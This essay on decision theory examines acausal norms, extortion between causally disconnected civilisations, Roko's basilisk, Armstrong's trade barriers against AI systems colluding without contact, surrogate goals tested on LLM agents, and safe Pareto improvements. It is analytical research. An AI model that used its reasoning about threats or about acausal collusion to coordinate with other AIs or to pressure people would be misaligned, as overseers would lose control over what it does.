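Most agents would give up very little by following such a norm. Few want to fill a region with suffering for its own sake, and an agent whose utility function has a negative side has much to lose if someone does. Members could also agree on the norm without agreeing on what to create. An agent whose aims are the reverse of another's is the exception. If one agent wants as much green as possible and another wants as little as possible, the second pessimises the first's utility whenever it fully pursues its own aims. The second agent could join only by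 giving up much of what it wants, and the suggested norm protects only those with whom an agent coordinates.

The norm would not protect the builders' animals, because the builders are not trying to make the compassionate civilisation's utility as low as possible. They cause 60 units of suffering because animals are useful to them, and they could cause far more if suffering were their aim. Protecting the animals would require a broader norm against causing harm as a side effect when avoiding it takes little sacrifice, and agents would have to agree on how much sacrifice counts as little. Violations would also be hard to prevent, because no civilisation can intervene in a region it can't reach. It can only refuse to cooperate with agents it predicts would break the norm.

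### Boundaries

Critch's own candidate is respect for boundaries, which means crossing them only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. He means things that separate one region from another, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall, the division between two social groups or a national border. "Get my consent before entering my home" is a norm of this kind, unlike "copy this season's fashions". He argues that reasoners everywhere can easily identify such boundaries, since they don't depend on anyone's taste, and can expect others to think of the same norms. On a cosmic scale, respect for boundaries would mean that aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and that a civilisation we can never meet should get it before filling our surroundings with copies of itself.

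The implications for distant harm are unclear. An animal's skin is a boundary, and builders who overwork the animal cross it without consent. But the edge of the builders' region is also a boundary, and the builders might say that how they treat their animals is their own affair, like the colour of Alice's house. The norm would protect the animals only if it required their consent, and much of the dispute is about whether distant agents would agree to that.

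Several readers doubt that boundaries are fundamental. One suggests that talking about preferences is simpler. In this reader's view, people mind intruders much more than unfashionable clothes, so a norm of giving people what they strongly want would already protect their homes. Another thinks Critch hasn't justified making boundaries so central and would leave them out.

A later reviewer finds the idea somewhat plausible but far from clear, and complains that Critch has produced little convincing mathematics to support it. The reviewer also thinks human moral philosophy is an unreliable guide to these norms because it reflects human biases and conditions on Earth, whereas norms among distant civilisations may depend on facts about the wider universe that we don't know. For example, if most civilisations hated logarithmic spirals for some reason we hadn't thought of, there would be a norm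 against making them that we were breaking unknowingly.

### Merging instead of norms

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked Critch why he expects norms at all. Each civilisation might instead work out its ultimate values, express them as a utility function and merge it with everyone else's. They would then all maximise the combined function, much as Oesterheld recommends. They wouldn't need a separate norm about animals, because the combined function would give some weight to suffering. Wei Dai said he couldn't see how to tell whether to expect norms or a merger.

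Critch replied that merging is a risky step that itself requires norms. The parties must decide whether to add or multiply their utilities, and how to treat anyone who has deliberately exaggerated its preferences. For example, adding the builders' utility to the compassionate civilisation's with equal weight favours machines, as before, by 90 to 40. But if the builders first alter themselves so that every building counts ten times as much, animals win by 940 (1,000 for the buildings, minus 60 for the suffering) to 900.

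John Nash's bargaining solution avoids this particular trick. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over some default. If the builders' gains all count ten times as much, every product grows tenfold, so the ranking stays the same. Treutlein prefers this kind of solution to adding up standardised utility functions, because the sum can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. He thinks Nash's solution might be a natural point for separated agents to converge on.

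Critch adds that some civilisations might do better by merging among themselves in opposition to the rest, so everyone would have to check for this before joining a combined utility function. Treutlein likewise finds that a subgroup can sometimes do better by leaving the compromise that Nash's solution selects, and that cooperation between two agents can leave a third worse off than no cooperation at all. Suppose a second civilisation of builders elsewhere also values buildings everywhere. If the two agreed to build more for each other's sake and used animals to do it, their trade would make the world worse for the compassionate civilisation.

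This is a good argument that merging requires some prior rules, but those rules might be about how to merge. It doesn't follow that the civilisations would adopt norms without going on to merge, or that their norms would protect animals.

Wei Dai also objects that most of the agents in Critch's society might be misaligned AIs that other civilisations created by accident, and that the norms such AIs would support are even harder to predict. He thinks humanity runs a high risk of losing control to AI, and sees no reason to think we are unusual among civilisations at our stage. Another reader expects the most aggressive expanders to control most of the resources and so have the most to offer in exchange. The builders, who want to build on as large a scale as they can, would then have more say over the norms than a civilisation that stayed small and looked after its animals.

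Powerful agents may also have less reason to accept norms that protect the weak. An agent that is kind only so that others will be kind to it can ignore those who could never help or harm it. The reviewer who mentions the spirals adds that humans may not be advanced enough to count as members of this society. Or we may count as members who have already broken its rules, in which case our treatment of animals could be a reason for others not to spare the things we care about.

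## The view that distant concern invites extortion and should be narrowed or redirected

A civilisation that cares about suffering everywhere will give something up to prevent it. This makes it a useful trading partner, but it might also attract an agent that threatens to create suffering only to gain concessions. One response is that the civilisation would be safer if it narrowed its concern or also cared about something else.

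### The extortion game

Armstrong describes extortion as a game between an extorter and a victim. The extorter can leave things as they are, which is the default, or make a threat. If it makes one, the victim can surrender or resist. If the victim resists, the extorter can carry out the threat or let the matter drop. This is extortion if four conditions hold:

- The extorter prefers surrender to every other outcome.
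- The victim prefers the default to surrender.
- The extorter prefers both the default and letting the matter drop to carrying out the threat.
- The victim prefers the default to having the threat carried out.

The last condition separates extortion from ordinary bargaining. A customer who threatens to walk out of a shop threatens only to return the shopkeeper to the default. An extorter threatens something worse than the default, so the victim would rather the extorter had never been able to make threats. This distinction assumes a settled default, but the parties often dispute what the default is.

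In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and care only about how much money they have. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but would cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless he sends her $1,000.

| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
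| Bob refuses and Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

All four conditions hold. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button only loses Alice $500, so he can safely refuse if he expects her to reconsider then. Her threat gives him a reason to pay only if she might press the button anyway, perhaps because she has bound herself to do so or wants to frighten her next victim. If Bob thinks she will press it with probability p, refusing costs him $10,000 × p in expectation, so paying $1,000 is cheaper when p is above 0.1. If Alice has bound herself, she gains $1,000 when he pays and loses $500 when he doesn't, so the threat is worth making if she thinks the probability that he will pay is above one-third.

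Paying may cost Bob more than $1,000, since others may hear of it and threaten him too. He may also be able to retaliate. Suppose he has a button that costs him $1,000 to press and destroys $2,000 of Alice's money, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat now costs her $2,500, so she has to be more than 71 per cent confident that he will pay for the threat to be worth making.

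### Extortion without contact

Alice can tell Bob what she wants, show him the button and see whether the money arrives, but distant extorters can do none of this. Suppose the builders value buildings wherever they are, and adopt a policy of tormenting animals, beyond anything their work requires, unless they predict that the compassionate civilisation will put up 30 buildings for them. The torment would cause 200 units of suffering and leave the builders with five fewer buildings. Putting up the 30 buildings would cause 20 units of suffering in the compassionate civilisation's own region.

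The builders have to predict that the civilisation exists, that it minds suffering outside its own region, that it will work out what they want, and that it will comply. They will never see the 30 buildings. If they torment the animals whenever they don't predict compliance, the policy gains them 30 buildings when it works and loses them five when it doesn't, so it is worthwhile only if they think it has at least a one-in-seven chance of working.

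The compassionate civilisation has an equally hard task. It has to predict that the builders exist, that they want buildings rather than forests or staples, and that they would torment the animals if they foresaw a refusal but not if they foresaw compliance. It also has to predict that what they foresee depends on how it decides. Let d be the amount by which refusing, instead of complying, raises the probability of the torment. Complying is better when 200 × d is greater than 20, so d must be above 0.1. If the civilisation thinks there is one chance in a thousand that such builders exist, then d is at most 0.001, and by complying it would accept 20 units of suffering to prevent at most 0.2 in expectation. Other extorters may torment animals wherever they predict that a civilisation would put up buildings for strangers, in which case d could be zero or negative.

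Under CDT, the civilisation can ignore the threat however well the builders predict its choices, because nothing it does affects them. The builders also have no causal reason to carry out the threat. Tormenting the animals would mean giving up five buildings and cannot change what the compassionate civilisation does. It would gain them no reputation with other distant victims, who will never hear of it. Building a machine to carry out the threat automatically would be just as useless. Causal reasoners who are in contact can give in to credible threats, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, but extortion at a distance would require both parties to reason in some other way.

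An agent who reasons in some other way may have a new reason not to extort, because her decision to extort is evidence that agents like her will extort others, including her. This reason barely applies to builders who want only buildings, since no distant agent can threaten them. Only an updateless builder, who chose a policy before knowing what it would value, might still consider that it could have been the victim.

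The builders are immune to extortion because their utility functions have no negative side. In *Acausal trade*, Armstrong claims that only utility functions with a negative side are vulnerable. A neighbour could still threaten to melt a staple counter's staples, so the claim must be limited to extorters who have no causal contact with their target. An agent who cares about average welfare is vulnerable even to a threat to create happy people, if they would be less happy than the average.

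Armstrong adds that every agent can be extorted in the looser sense of getting a bad deal. A stranger who could easily make 30 staples might offer the staple counter only one and demand a lot in return. If she values that staple more than what she gives up, she is still better off than with no deal.

### Threats against simulated copies

An extorter might try to give even a causal decision theorist a reason to comply by simulating her. Suppose it runs nine simulations of an agent, each with her memories and facing her choice, and torments any that refuses. If she can't tell which of the ten she is and considers them equally likely, she should assign a 90 per cent probability to being a simulation. A simulated agent who refuses causes her own punishment, because the extorter is watching her. If complying lowers her utility by 1 and torment lowers it by 100, refusing lowers her expected utility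 by 90. The threat can therefore work even if she doesn't care about distant beings, as long as she cares about what happens to her next.

These figures assume that the extorter exists and has copied her. If she thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance of that, her probability of being one of the nine copies is at most about nine in a million, and the expected torment falls below 0.001. On some ways of counting, the extorter could raise this probability by running more copies, but it would still have to know whom to copy. Because it never observes her, it would have to reconstruct her memories from general knowledge of how minds arise, or simulate vast numbers of possible people in the hope of including her.

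She would also have to know what it wanted. If she can imagine one simulator that punishes refusal, she can imagine another that punishes compliance or rewards refusal. A punishment that is equally likely whatever she does gives her no reason to choose one act over the other. That holds even if, as people who worry about such threats sometimes say, the possibility of being punished either way makes things worse. Learning about the idea doesn't by itself make her a useful target, because an extorter gains nothing by threatening someone who doesn't know its demand. Tormenting a copy also has no effect on the original, so the extorter has no more causal reason to do it than the builders have to torment their animals.

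### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat of this kind comes from a thought experiment that Roko Mijic posted in July 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum Yudkowsky had founded. In it, an otherwise benevolent future superintelligent AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. The expectation of punishment would lead people to help. According to a later account, Roko meant this as an argument against building such an AI. Yudkowsky removed the post and banned discussion of it for five years, which made it far more famous.

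Like the case of an ancestor and a descendant, this is not quite a case of causal disconnection. The threat is also weak, because once the AI exists, punishing anyone would use up resources without bringing it into existence any sooner. Yudkowsky made this objection and added that such blackmail could succeed only if people knew much more about the future agent than they do. If nobody can predict whether a particular AI would punish them, its actual policy doesn't affect what they do, so it gains nothing by adopting a policy of punishment.

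Critics have also compared the argument to Pascal's wager, according to which we should try to believe in God because the possible punishment for disbelief is infinite. Just as other gods might punish that belief, other AIs might punish people who had helped the first one.

### Caring about less

Readers of the same forum debated a short story in which 2,376 aliens, who are small black spheres, land on Earth. They have obtained brain scans that some people posted online, and they are torturing a trillion simulations of these people until humanity marches its ten billion citizens into death camps. General Thud's assistant, Fred, adds up the suffering and recommends surrender. Thud, who doesn't care about simulations, fires him and goes back to sleep. Fred starts having nightmares, and an analyst offers him a procedure for changing his preferences.

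One reader defends Thud by arguing that it is risky to have preferences that others can easily thwart. If you hated heaps with a non-prime number of pebbles, aliens could extort you by building such heaps on their own planet and sending you pictures. On this view, the further away something is, the more foolish it is to care about it.

Others reply that the aliens have power over Fred because he cares about the simulations and because he gives in to threats. The story gives no reason to blame his concern and not his giving in. The aliens could also threaten him without simulations, by threatening to exterminate China or by kidnapping most of the human race and threatening the captives. Anything someone cares about could be used against them, so only something that cares about nothing, such as a rock, is completely safe. Another reader imagines a dying man who can earn a dollar by pressing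 a button that will kill a billion people in China after his death. If he should care only about what might affect him, he should press it, but few people would call that sane.

The aliens in the story are in contact with Earth. If the compassionate civilisation stopped caring about beings beyond its reach, it would lose its reason to make deals that protect them. In the earlier example, it could accept 20 units of suffering at home to spare the builders' animals 60, a net gain of 40 by its present standards. The threatened torment would amount to 200 units, five times that gain, so by those standards narrowing its concern would be worthwhile only if doing so reduced the probability of the torment by more than a fifth of the probability of the deal. Both probabilities would be hard to estimate.

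It is also doubtful that narrowing the concern would make the torment less likely. One reader of the story points out that the aliens might suspect that Fred hadn't really changed, and try the threat anyway because it took little effort. The builders would have even less evidence of a change. If they rely on a general belief that evolved civilisations mind suffering, one civilisation's change of heart will not affect their prediction. If they instead predict this civilisation's reasoning accurately, they would also foresee a decision to refuse, so the civilisation could refuse and keep its concern for the animals.

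Tobias Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), mentions a milder proposal by Armstrong to cut off the utility function at a certain level so that threats can't grow without limit. Suppose the compassionate civilisation treats any amount of distant suffering above 100 units as no worse than 100. If there is no other distant suffering, the threat of 200 units now counts for only 100, and d has to be above 0.2 before the civilisation complies. But if there are already more than 100 units elsewhere, the civilisation no longer cares whether distant suffering increases, and it would give nothing for a small reduction. The limit also has to apply only to distant suffering, because if it applied to the total, a civilisation that believed the universe was full of suffering would stop minding suffering at home.

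### Trade barriers

Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* proposes changing an agent's utility function to remove whatever it gains from distant partners while leaving its ordinary aims unchanged. He wanted to prevent AI systems from colluding without contact.

Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. They are causally disconnected and reason identically. Each can make either ten of what the other wants or one of what it wants itself. Since they will choose alike, each gets ten if both cooperate and one if both defect, so they cooperate.

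Now suppose that an event X, which is almost certain to happen, switches Clippy on. Let p be the number of paperclips, and write ¬X for X's not happening. Armstrong replaces Clippy's utility function p with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X),

where E(p | ¬X) is the number of paperclips to expect if Clippy had never been switched on. He makes the corresponding change to Stapley.

| | Paperclips, p | Paperclips expected without Clippy | p′ |
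|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Stapley can't tell whether Clippy is on, so if Stapley is a cooperator, it makes ten paperclips either way, and the subtraction cancels them. If both defect, Clippy makes the one paperclip itself, so it still counts. Both agents therefore defect. One reader describes the change as making an agent care about its own positive impact on the number of paperclips instead of how many there are.

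Armstrong's essay is about trade, but the same subtraction would make a threat ineffective. If the builders predict a refusal, they torment the animals whether or not the compassionate civilisation ever existed, because they can't check. A civilisation with a barrier would subtract those 200 units because the torment would have happened without it. Complying would still lower its utility by 20 units at home, so it would refuse.

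This has the same drawbacks as narrowing its concern. Clippy and Stapley each end up with one item instead of ten, and the compassionate civilisation would no longer make the deal that spared the builders' animals. If the builders carried out their threat anyway, the animals would suffer just as much, even though the civilisation no longer counted their suffering. A reader suggests that a designer might block some acausal trades and allow others. Blocking only threats would be much more attractive, but the designer would need a way to tell threats from trades.

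The barrier can also distort what the agent does at home. Another reader worries that the agent might replace other paperclip makers with its own subordinates, so that their output counted as its own impact. The barrier also deters extorters only if they know about it. When a reader asked whether distant agents could tell p from p′, the reply was that they could assign a probability to each, as in all acausal trade. The builders would have to think it likely that a civilisation that appeared to care about suffering everywhere had installed a barrier.

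### Surrogate goals

An agent could instead keep its concern and give extorters something harmless to threaten. Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Yudkowsky later suggested something similar independently. Baumann's 2017 essay introduced the term "surrogate goal".

Baumann imagines someone who fears death threats and so adds a new term V to her utility function U. V makes her care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres in diameter. An extorter who would have threatened to kill her can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still give in, since she would find the sphere horrendous. But if the extorter carries out the threat, the result is only a lump of metal by her original standards.

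Suppose the compassionate civilisation would comply with nine threats in ten, and the builders would always carry out the tenth. The expected suffering per threat is then 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38 units. With a surrogate goal that worked perfectly, it would be 18. The civilisation would still allow suffering at home to prevent spheres that it originally had no reason to mind. The goal also wouldn't help the builders' working animals, whose suffering isn't part of a threat and would continue.

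Baumann says a surrogate goal shouldn't interfere with ordinary life, so he chooses something that almost never occurs. (The agent could also mind the spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat.) The goal also shouldn't overlap with what she already values, or an extorter could attack both at once. Finally, he wants threats to stay about as attractive to extorters as before. She would face more threats if the change made them more profitable, but if it made them less profitable, extorters might punish her for it by harming what she really cares about.

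This balance is hard to strike when the agent doesn't know how much the extorter would give up to carry out a threat. Baumann identifies this as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and models it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019). Suppose that some builders would have to forgo three buildings to torment animals and others seven, and the compassionate civilisation can't tell which kind it faces. If making a sphere means forgoing five buildings, the first kind will still torment animals. If it means forgoing only two, both kinds will prefer spheres, but every builder will then give up less to carry out a threat, so some who wouldn't otherwise have made threats may do so.

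Yudkowsky rejected the idea because the new utility function is unstable. Once the agent truly hates platinum spheres, it has the same reason to protect itself from threats about spheres, so it may adopt another surrogate goal or try to remove the first. Baumann replies that the agent could also come to value keeping its new goals. An updateless agent wouldn't need to change its goals. It could respond to threats about spheres as if it hated them, because that policy serves its original utility function best.

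There is some evidence that designers could build this kind of response into an artificial agent. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models respond to a threat to burn $100 as they would to a threat such as spending $100 on advertisements against a business. They tested the models on 101 scenarios. Just describing the surrogate goal in the prompt worked much less well than further training, or than a procedure in which the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation without seeing the original. The experiments tested how the threatened agent responds, but not whether a threatener would switch targets. Oesterheld and colleagues say that depends on whether the threatener trusts that the agent cares about both targets equally.

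Such trust would be hard to establish without contact. Baumann suggests that an agent should announce the change before making it, because afterwards she has a reason to keep the new goal secret. The compassionate civilisation can't announce anything to the builders. They may infer that it minds suffering, as many civilisations probably do, but they could hardly guess that it had chosen platinum spheres of a particular diameter. Baumann notes that agents who can't communicate might need to converge on an obvious choice, though an obvious choice is more likely to be something they already care about. If the builders never learn of the surrogate goal, they will threaten the animals as before. Baumann points out that the agent is then no worse off than if she had kept her original goals. The surrogate goal would help only against an extorter that could predict her in great detail.

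### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of arrangements that make conflict less harmful without changing who gives way. A Pareto improvement leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, call a change to the parties' instructions a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves nobody worse off however they would otherwise have bargained.

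In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries discover oil in the desert between them. Each appoints an expert commission to decide whether to demand the desert or yield it. If both send armies to demand it, there is a war. If both sent only their leaders, conflicting demands would do no harm, but neither country wants to disarm alone, because an army always defeats a country without one. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose that both countries instruct their commissions to leave the armies at home and to act as if a clash between the leaders were as bad as war.

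| | Value with armies | Value without armies, by the commissions' instructions | Value without armies, to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| **One demands, the other yields** | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| **Both yield** | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions will make the same choices with or without armies, because they face the same payoffs either way. Whichever country would have won the desert still wins it, and if both would have gone to war, each gets 1 instead of −3. The countries don't have to agree on what division would be fair or on who would have backed down. Surrogate goals are attractive mainly for the same reason. An extorter loses nothing by threatening a sphere, provided the threat takes the same resources and works as often, so it has no reason to resist the change.

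The countries must be able to see each other's instructions, and the instructions must be binding. Each country agrees to disarm only if the other does, because otherwise one could wait for its neighbour to disarm and then invade. Some safe Pareto improvements require only one party to change its instructions, but the other must still know about the change.

A change that benefits everyone might still fail because each party fears that joining will weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem using computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program works out what would happen if both kept their original demands. If the result would be wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, they keep their original demands. Suppose two assistants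 are arranging a meeting between two people. One time is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite, there is no meeting and each person gets 0. Programs that can renegotiate could settle on the third time.

The assistants could still disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program offers. They prove that players lose nothing by using programs that together guarantee each player at least their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in this example. The proof assumes that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. According to a later research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where the three worked,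 the procedure needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

The agenda also describes a moral hazard. If failed bargaining no longer leads to war, each side may make larger demands. Each side should therefore join only if it can verify that the other's demands are no larger than they would have been if it had not joined. Programs with readable code may be able to show this. The builders and the compassionate civilisation would each have to predict, accurately enough to rely on it, what the other would have demanded in a situation that never arises.

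Newer versions make safe Pareto improvements more widely available, but they don't remove this difficulty. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), players settle a dispute by playing a game with meaningless tokens, after committing to real actions that depend on the result. In a version of Chicken where each player loses 9 if neither swerves, this scheme moves every payoff halfway towards 5, so each player loses only 2 in a crash. The players must sometimes pay each other to make this work. Allowing such payments made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common in randomly generated games, but disconnected agents can't pay each other. They could each commit to destroying some of their own gains, which the paper shows can also make new improvements possible. However, the scheme requires joint, binding commitments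 before play begins, and neither agent could ever see whether the other had made one.

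## The view that refusing every threat removes the reason to make it

Narrower concerns, trade barriers and surrogate goals all protect an agent by changing what it wants or how it responds. A simpler defence is for the compassionate civilisation to keep its concern for distant animals but resolve to give nothing to anyone who would torment animals to get something from it. If extorters foresee this, they have no reason to threaten it.

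### When a threat is worth making

Let G be what an extorter gains if the victim surrenders, k what it loses by carrying out the threat, and s the probability of surrender. An extorter who always carries out its threats can expect sG − (1 − s)k from making one, and nothing from staying quiet. Threatening therefore pays only if

s > k/(G + k).

This gives the earlier figure of one-third for Alice, who wanted $1,000 from Bob and would lose $500 by pressing her button, and one-seventh for the builders.

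A victim can sometimes give in and still be below the threshold. If Bob paid one time in four, Alice would still lose $125 on average by threatening him. But Bob may not know k, and the threshold falls as k does. If pressing the button lost Alice only $1, threats would be profitable if more than one victim in 1,001 gave in. When k is zero, any chance of surrender gives her a reason to make the threat. If victims always refuse, she neither gains nor loses by making it, so she has no reason either way. In practice, choosing a victim and composing a threat takes some effort. If avoiding this effort is worth m to her, s has to exceed (k + m)/(G + k), which is above zero even when k is zero.

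An extorter who never carries out its threats loses nothing when a victim refuses, just like one whose k is zero, but its threats work only on victims who don't know it is bluffing. An extorter can also carry out its threats with some probability p. Its expected loss from a refusal is then pk, and the threshold falls to pk/(G + pk). A p just above 0.1 is enough to give Bob a reason to pay, and Alice then needs only about a 5 per cent chance that he will, instead of 33 per cent. A victim who occasionally gives in is therefore more exposed than the one-third figure suggests, which is an argument for refusing every time.

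### Threats received and threats foreseen

Refusal is easier to recommend in advance than to someone who has just opened a blackmail letter. Yudkowsky and Soares use such a case to argue for FDT. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both her and the agent, and she has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. Here k/(G + k) is about 99.9 per cent, so the threat is worth making only if she is almost certain of being paid. She is a perfect predictor, and she runs the program only if she foresees payment.

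If the letter arrives, a CDT agent pays, because paying loses her $1,000 and refusing loses her $1,000,000. An EDT agent also pays, because the program is already running and refusing would be evidence that she will lose the larger sum. The blackmailer can predict both responses, so she can safely blackmail either agent. An FDT agent asks what would follow if her decision procedure responded to such letters by refusing. The blackmailer would have foreseen the refusal and never run the program, so the agent refuses and, as a result, never gets a letter.

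Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of CDT and EDT would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse before the blackmailer made her prediction. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself, it is also rational to act predictably as if you had.

Their other blackmail case separates EDT from CDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. Under EDT, she pays on receiving the letter because paying is conclusive evidence that the house is sound. If one house in ten has termites, an agent who would pay gets the letter in the other nine cases. She loses an average of $900 more than an agent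 who would refuse, and her house is just as likely to have termites. Under CDT, she refuses because her payment can't affect the termites. Under FDT, she refuses because her decision procedure affects whether she gets the letter but not whether the house has termites.

| | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The blackmail program is already running** | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| **The termite letter has arrived** | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |
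| **The agent foresees blackmail and can bind herself first** | Binds herself to refuse | Binds herself to refuse | Refuses without binding herself |

A distant victim never receives a letter stating the threat. Under CDT the compassionate civilisation ignores the builders, but under EDT its choice depends on what it already believes about them. If it knows only that some builders threaten civilisations that would comply, refusing is good news because it suggests that nobody has threatened it. But if it is convinced that the builders have already committed to tormenting animals unless they foresee compliance, refusing is evidence that the animals are suffering, just as it would be if a letter had arrived.

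Under FDT, the civilisation would ask whether the builders would have adopted the policy if they had foreseen a refusal. If they would not have, the civilisation has a reason to refuse.

### Extorters who predict badly or threaten regardless

Despite its reputation, FDT doesn't recommend refusing every threat. Suppose the blackmailer with the program wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the people who would refuse. A policy of refusing then loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent should refuse, even though the letter in her hand proves that the blackmailer got her wrong. If the error rate is above 0.1 per cent, she should pay. (They give 0.011 per cent as a rate at which she would pay, presumably a slip for 0.11 per cent.)

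More generally, suppose an extorter demands D, threatens a loss of L, and always carries out its threats. Refusing is the better policy if L times the probability that a refuser is threatened is less than D times the probability that a payer is threatened. For Bob, refusing is better only if payers are threatened more than ten times as often as refusers. If Alice threatens everybody, refusing doesn't change how often he is threatened, so he should pay.

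This seems to reward extorters for ignoring what they could predict. A defender of refusal can reply that Bob should consider why Alice threatens everybody. If she does so because enough of her victims give in, Bob's reasoning may affect her after all, provided that other victims reason as he does. Suppose that 40 per cent of her potential victims reason like Bob, and that half of the others give in. If Bob's group gives in, 70 per cent of victims do so in total. If it refuses, only 30 per cent give in, which is too few to make her threats worthwhile. But if Bob's group were only 20 per cent of the victims, 40 per cent would still give in when it refused. Alice would keep making threats, and the refusers would lose everything. If she makes threats out of blind habit, no policy of theirs can influence her, and they should treat her as they would a natural hazard.

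The result for the compassionate civilisation depends on how the builders decide when to torment animals. The civilisation would have to put up the 30 buildings without receiving a demand, so complying always causes 20 units of suffering at home.

| The builders' policy | If the civilisation refuses | If the civilisation complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Go by a general statistic about civilisations** | 200 units of torment or none, depending on the statistic | The same, plus 20 units at home |
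| **Predict its decision, and threaten only if that would work** | No torment | 20 units at home |
| **Predict its decision, and punish every refusal** | 200 units of torment | 20 units at home |

Complying helps only against builders who predict accurately and punish every refusal, including refusals they foresaw. By the earlier figures, the civilisation should comply only if it thinks the chance that such builders exist is more than one in ten. Poor prediction weakens the case for refusal when the victim has already received a letter, but not here, because giving in can't placate builders whose prediction doesn't depend on what the civilisation decides.

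Refusal can't deter anyone who does the harm for its own sake. If the builders enjoyed tormenting animals as much as having five more buildings, k would be −5, and they would gain from the torment even if nobody surrendered. They would not be extorters in Armstrong's sense, because an extorter would prefer not to carry out its threat. The compassionate civilisation could try to offer them something they valued more than the torment, as it would in any other trade. But if it were known to make such offers, ordinary extorters would have a reason to pretend to be sadists. Refusal also doesn't help the animals that the builders use for hauling, because their suffering isn't part of any threat.

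### Refusing after the threat has arrived

Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if exposed, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of one dollar. She predicts people extremely well, though not infallibly, and you are certain you will never be in this situation again. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) thinks you would be insane not to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer one of your options. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

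Schwarz also questions whether followers of FDT do better. Among people facing the blackmailer, those who pay lose a dollar and those who refuse are ruined. Refusers do better only if we also count the threats that are never made because they would refuse. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent would want to count these, but he doesn't think they determine which act is rational. Some environments would also penalize agents for following FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand, but they admit that they can't yet define fairness precisely.

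An engineer might get the same protection without a new decision theory. Schwarz suggests giving a causal decision theorist enough pride that she would rather be ruined than submit. Refusing then has better consequences by her own standards, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Like a surrogate goal, this changes the agent's utility function. The pride might also have to be very strong. If an extorter in contact with the compassionate civilisation demanded something that would cause 20 units of suffering, and threatened to cause 200 otherwise, the civilisation would refuse only if it minded submitting more than it minded the extra 180 units.

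A reader defends FDT by arguing that the person deciding whether to pay may not be real. She may be a version of the victim whom the blackmailer imagines before sending anything, in which case her decision determines whether the threat is made. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) gives a more violent example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. The last person in the universe has to take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. If she had predicted the opposite, she would have put no bomb there. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.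 According to MacAskill, the agent should take the box with the bomb under FDT, because an agent whose decision procedure chooses the left box will nearly always find it empty and save $100. He thinks that under any plausible theory, an agent who knows exactly what each option will bring must choose the best one.

Abram Demski, a researcher who defends updateless theories, replied to MacAskill that we should judge a policy by the probabilities that define the problem, which give an agent who would take the left box one chance in a trillion trillion of burning. The policy is therefore worthwhile unless she would pay about 10²⁶ dollars to avoid that death. Demski compares an agent who does find the bomb to a gambler who complains about a good bet because he has just lost it. The comparison is imperfect because the gambler can't withdraw his stake after seeing the dice, whereas the agent can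 still take the right box, just as someone who has received a blackmail letter can still pay.

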